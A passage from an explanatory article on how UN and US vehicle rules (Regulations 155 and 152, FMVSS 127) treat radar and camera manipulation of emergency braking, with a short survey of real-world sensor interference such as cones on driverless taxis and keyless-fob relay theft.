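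The US has no binding counterpart to UN Regulation 155. NHTSA's voluntary guidance, *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), is more explicit about sensors than the UN rule. It advises manufacturers to consider radar jamming and spoofing, camera blinding and altered road signs.

### Emergency-braking rules

UN Regulation 152 and the US standard FMVSS 127 both require emergency braking to work in track tests with dummy vehicles and pedestrians. The tests don't include an attacker, and manufacturers can choose which sensors and fusion rule to use.

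Some requirements in the vehicle rules are still relevant to manipulation. Regulation 152 requires that electric and magnetic fields do not impair the system, which manufacturers demonstrate with a standard electromagnetic compatibility test. That test uses frequencies far below a radar's 77 GHz and does not imitate a radar echo. The regulation also requires manufacturers to design the system to avoid braking when no collision is imminent.

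FMVSS 127, the standard set by NHTSA's 2024 rule, includes two tests for false braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. The system may not add more than 0.25 $g$ of braking in either test. The steel plate resembles a radar phantom because it can return a strong echo although nothing blocks the road. But an attacker's phantom, unlike the plate, can move like a real car.

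The US standard also requires the system to detect malfunctions, including loss of performance from a blocked sensor, and to alert the driver with a warning light. Crude jamming might trigger this light, but a false echo that looks normal would not.

| Rule | Status | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding in the EU | New models since July 2022, all new cars since July 2024 |
| UN Regulation 152, braking for vehicles | Binding in the EU | New models since July 2022, all new cars since July 2024 |
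| UN Regulation 152, braking for pedestrians and cyclists | Binding in the EU | New models since July 2024, all new cars since July 2026 |
| FMVSS 127 | Binding in the US from its compliance date | September 2029 in the 2024 rule, a year later for small manufacturers |
| ISO/SAE 21434 and ISO 21448 | Voluntary | None |

The US date is the least certain. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers in the US, challenged the rule in court in January 2025.

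### Attacks outside research

As of October 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a malicious attack deceiving the radar or camera of a privately owned car in traffic. Researchers carried out the demonstrations on Tesla cars and other products.

People have interfered with vehicle sensors in simpler ways. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Some Tesla owners have hung weights on the steering wheel to make Autopilot detect a hand on it, and in 2018 NHTSA ordered a company to stop selling a device for this purpose. Both cases show that people will manipulate a car's sensors if it is easy and they have a reason, although neither involved a collision-warning system that combines radar and camera.

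Car thieves already use a technical method that resembles the relay attack on radar. They pick up the signal of a keyless-entry fob inside a house and relay it to the car, which unlocks as if the fob were nearby. This helps them steal the car, but an attacker usually gains nothing by making a stranger's car brake.

The lack of confirmed cases is only limited evidence that no attacks have happened, because an attack could be mistaken for a malfunction. A successful phantom attack would look like the unexplained braking that thousands of owners have reported, and a successful hiding attack would look like an ordinary failure to detect an obstacle. To tell an attack from a malfunction, investigators would probably need the raw radar signal or camera images from that moment, which the car may not have stored.
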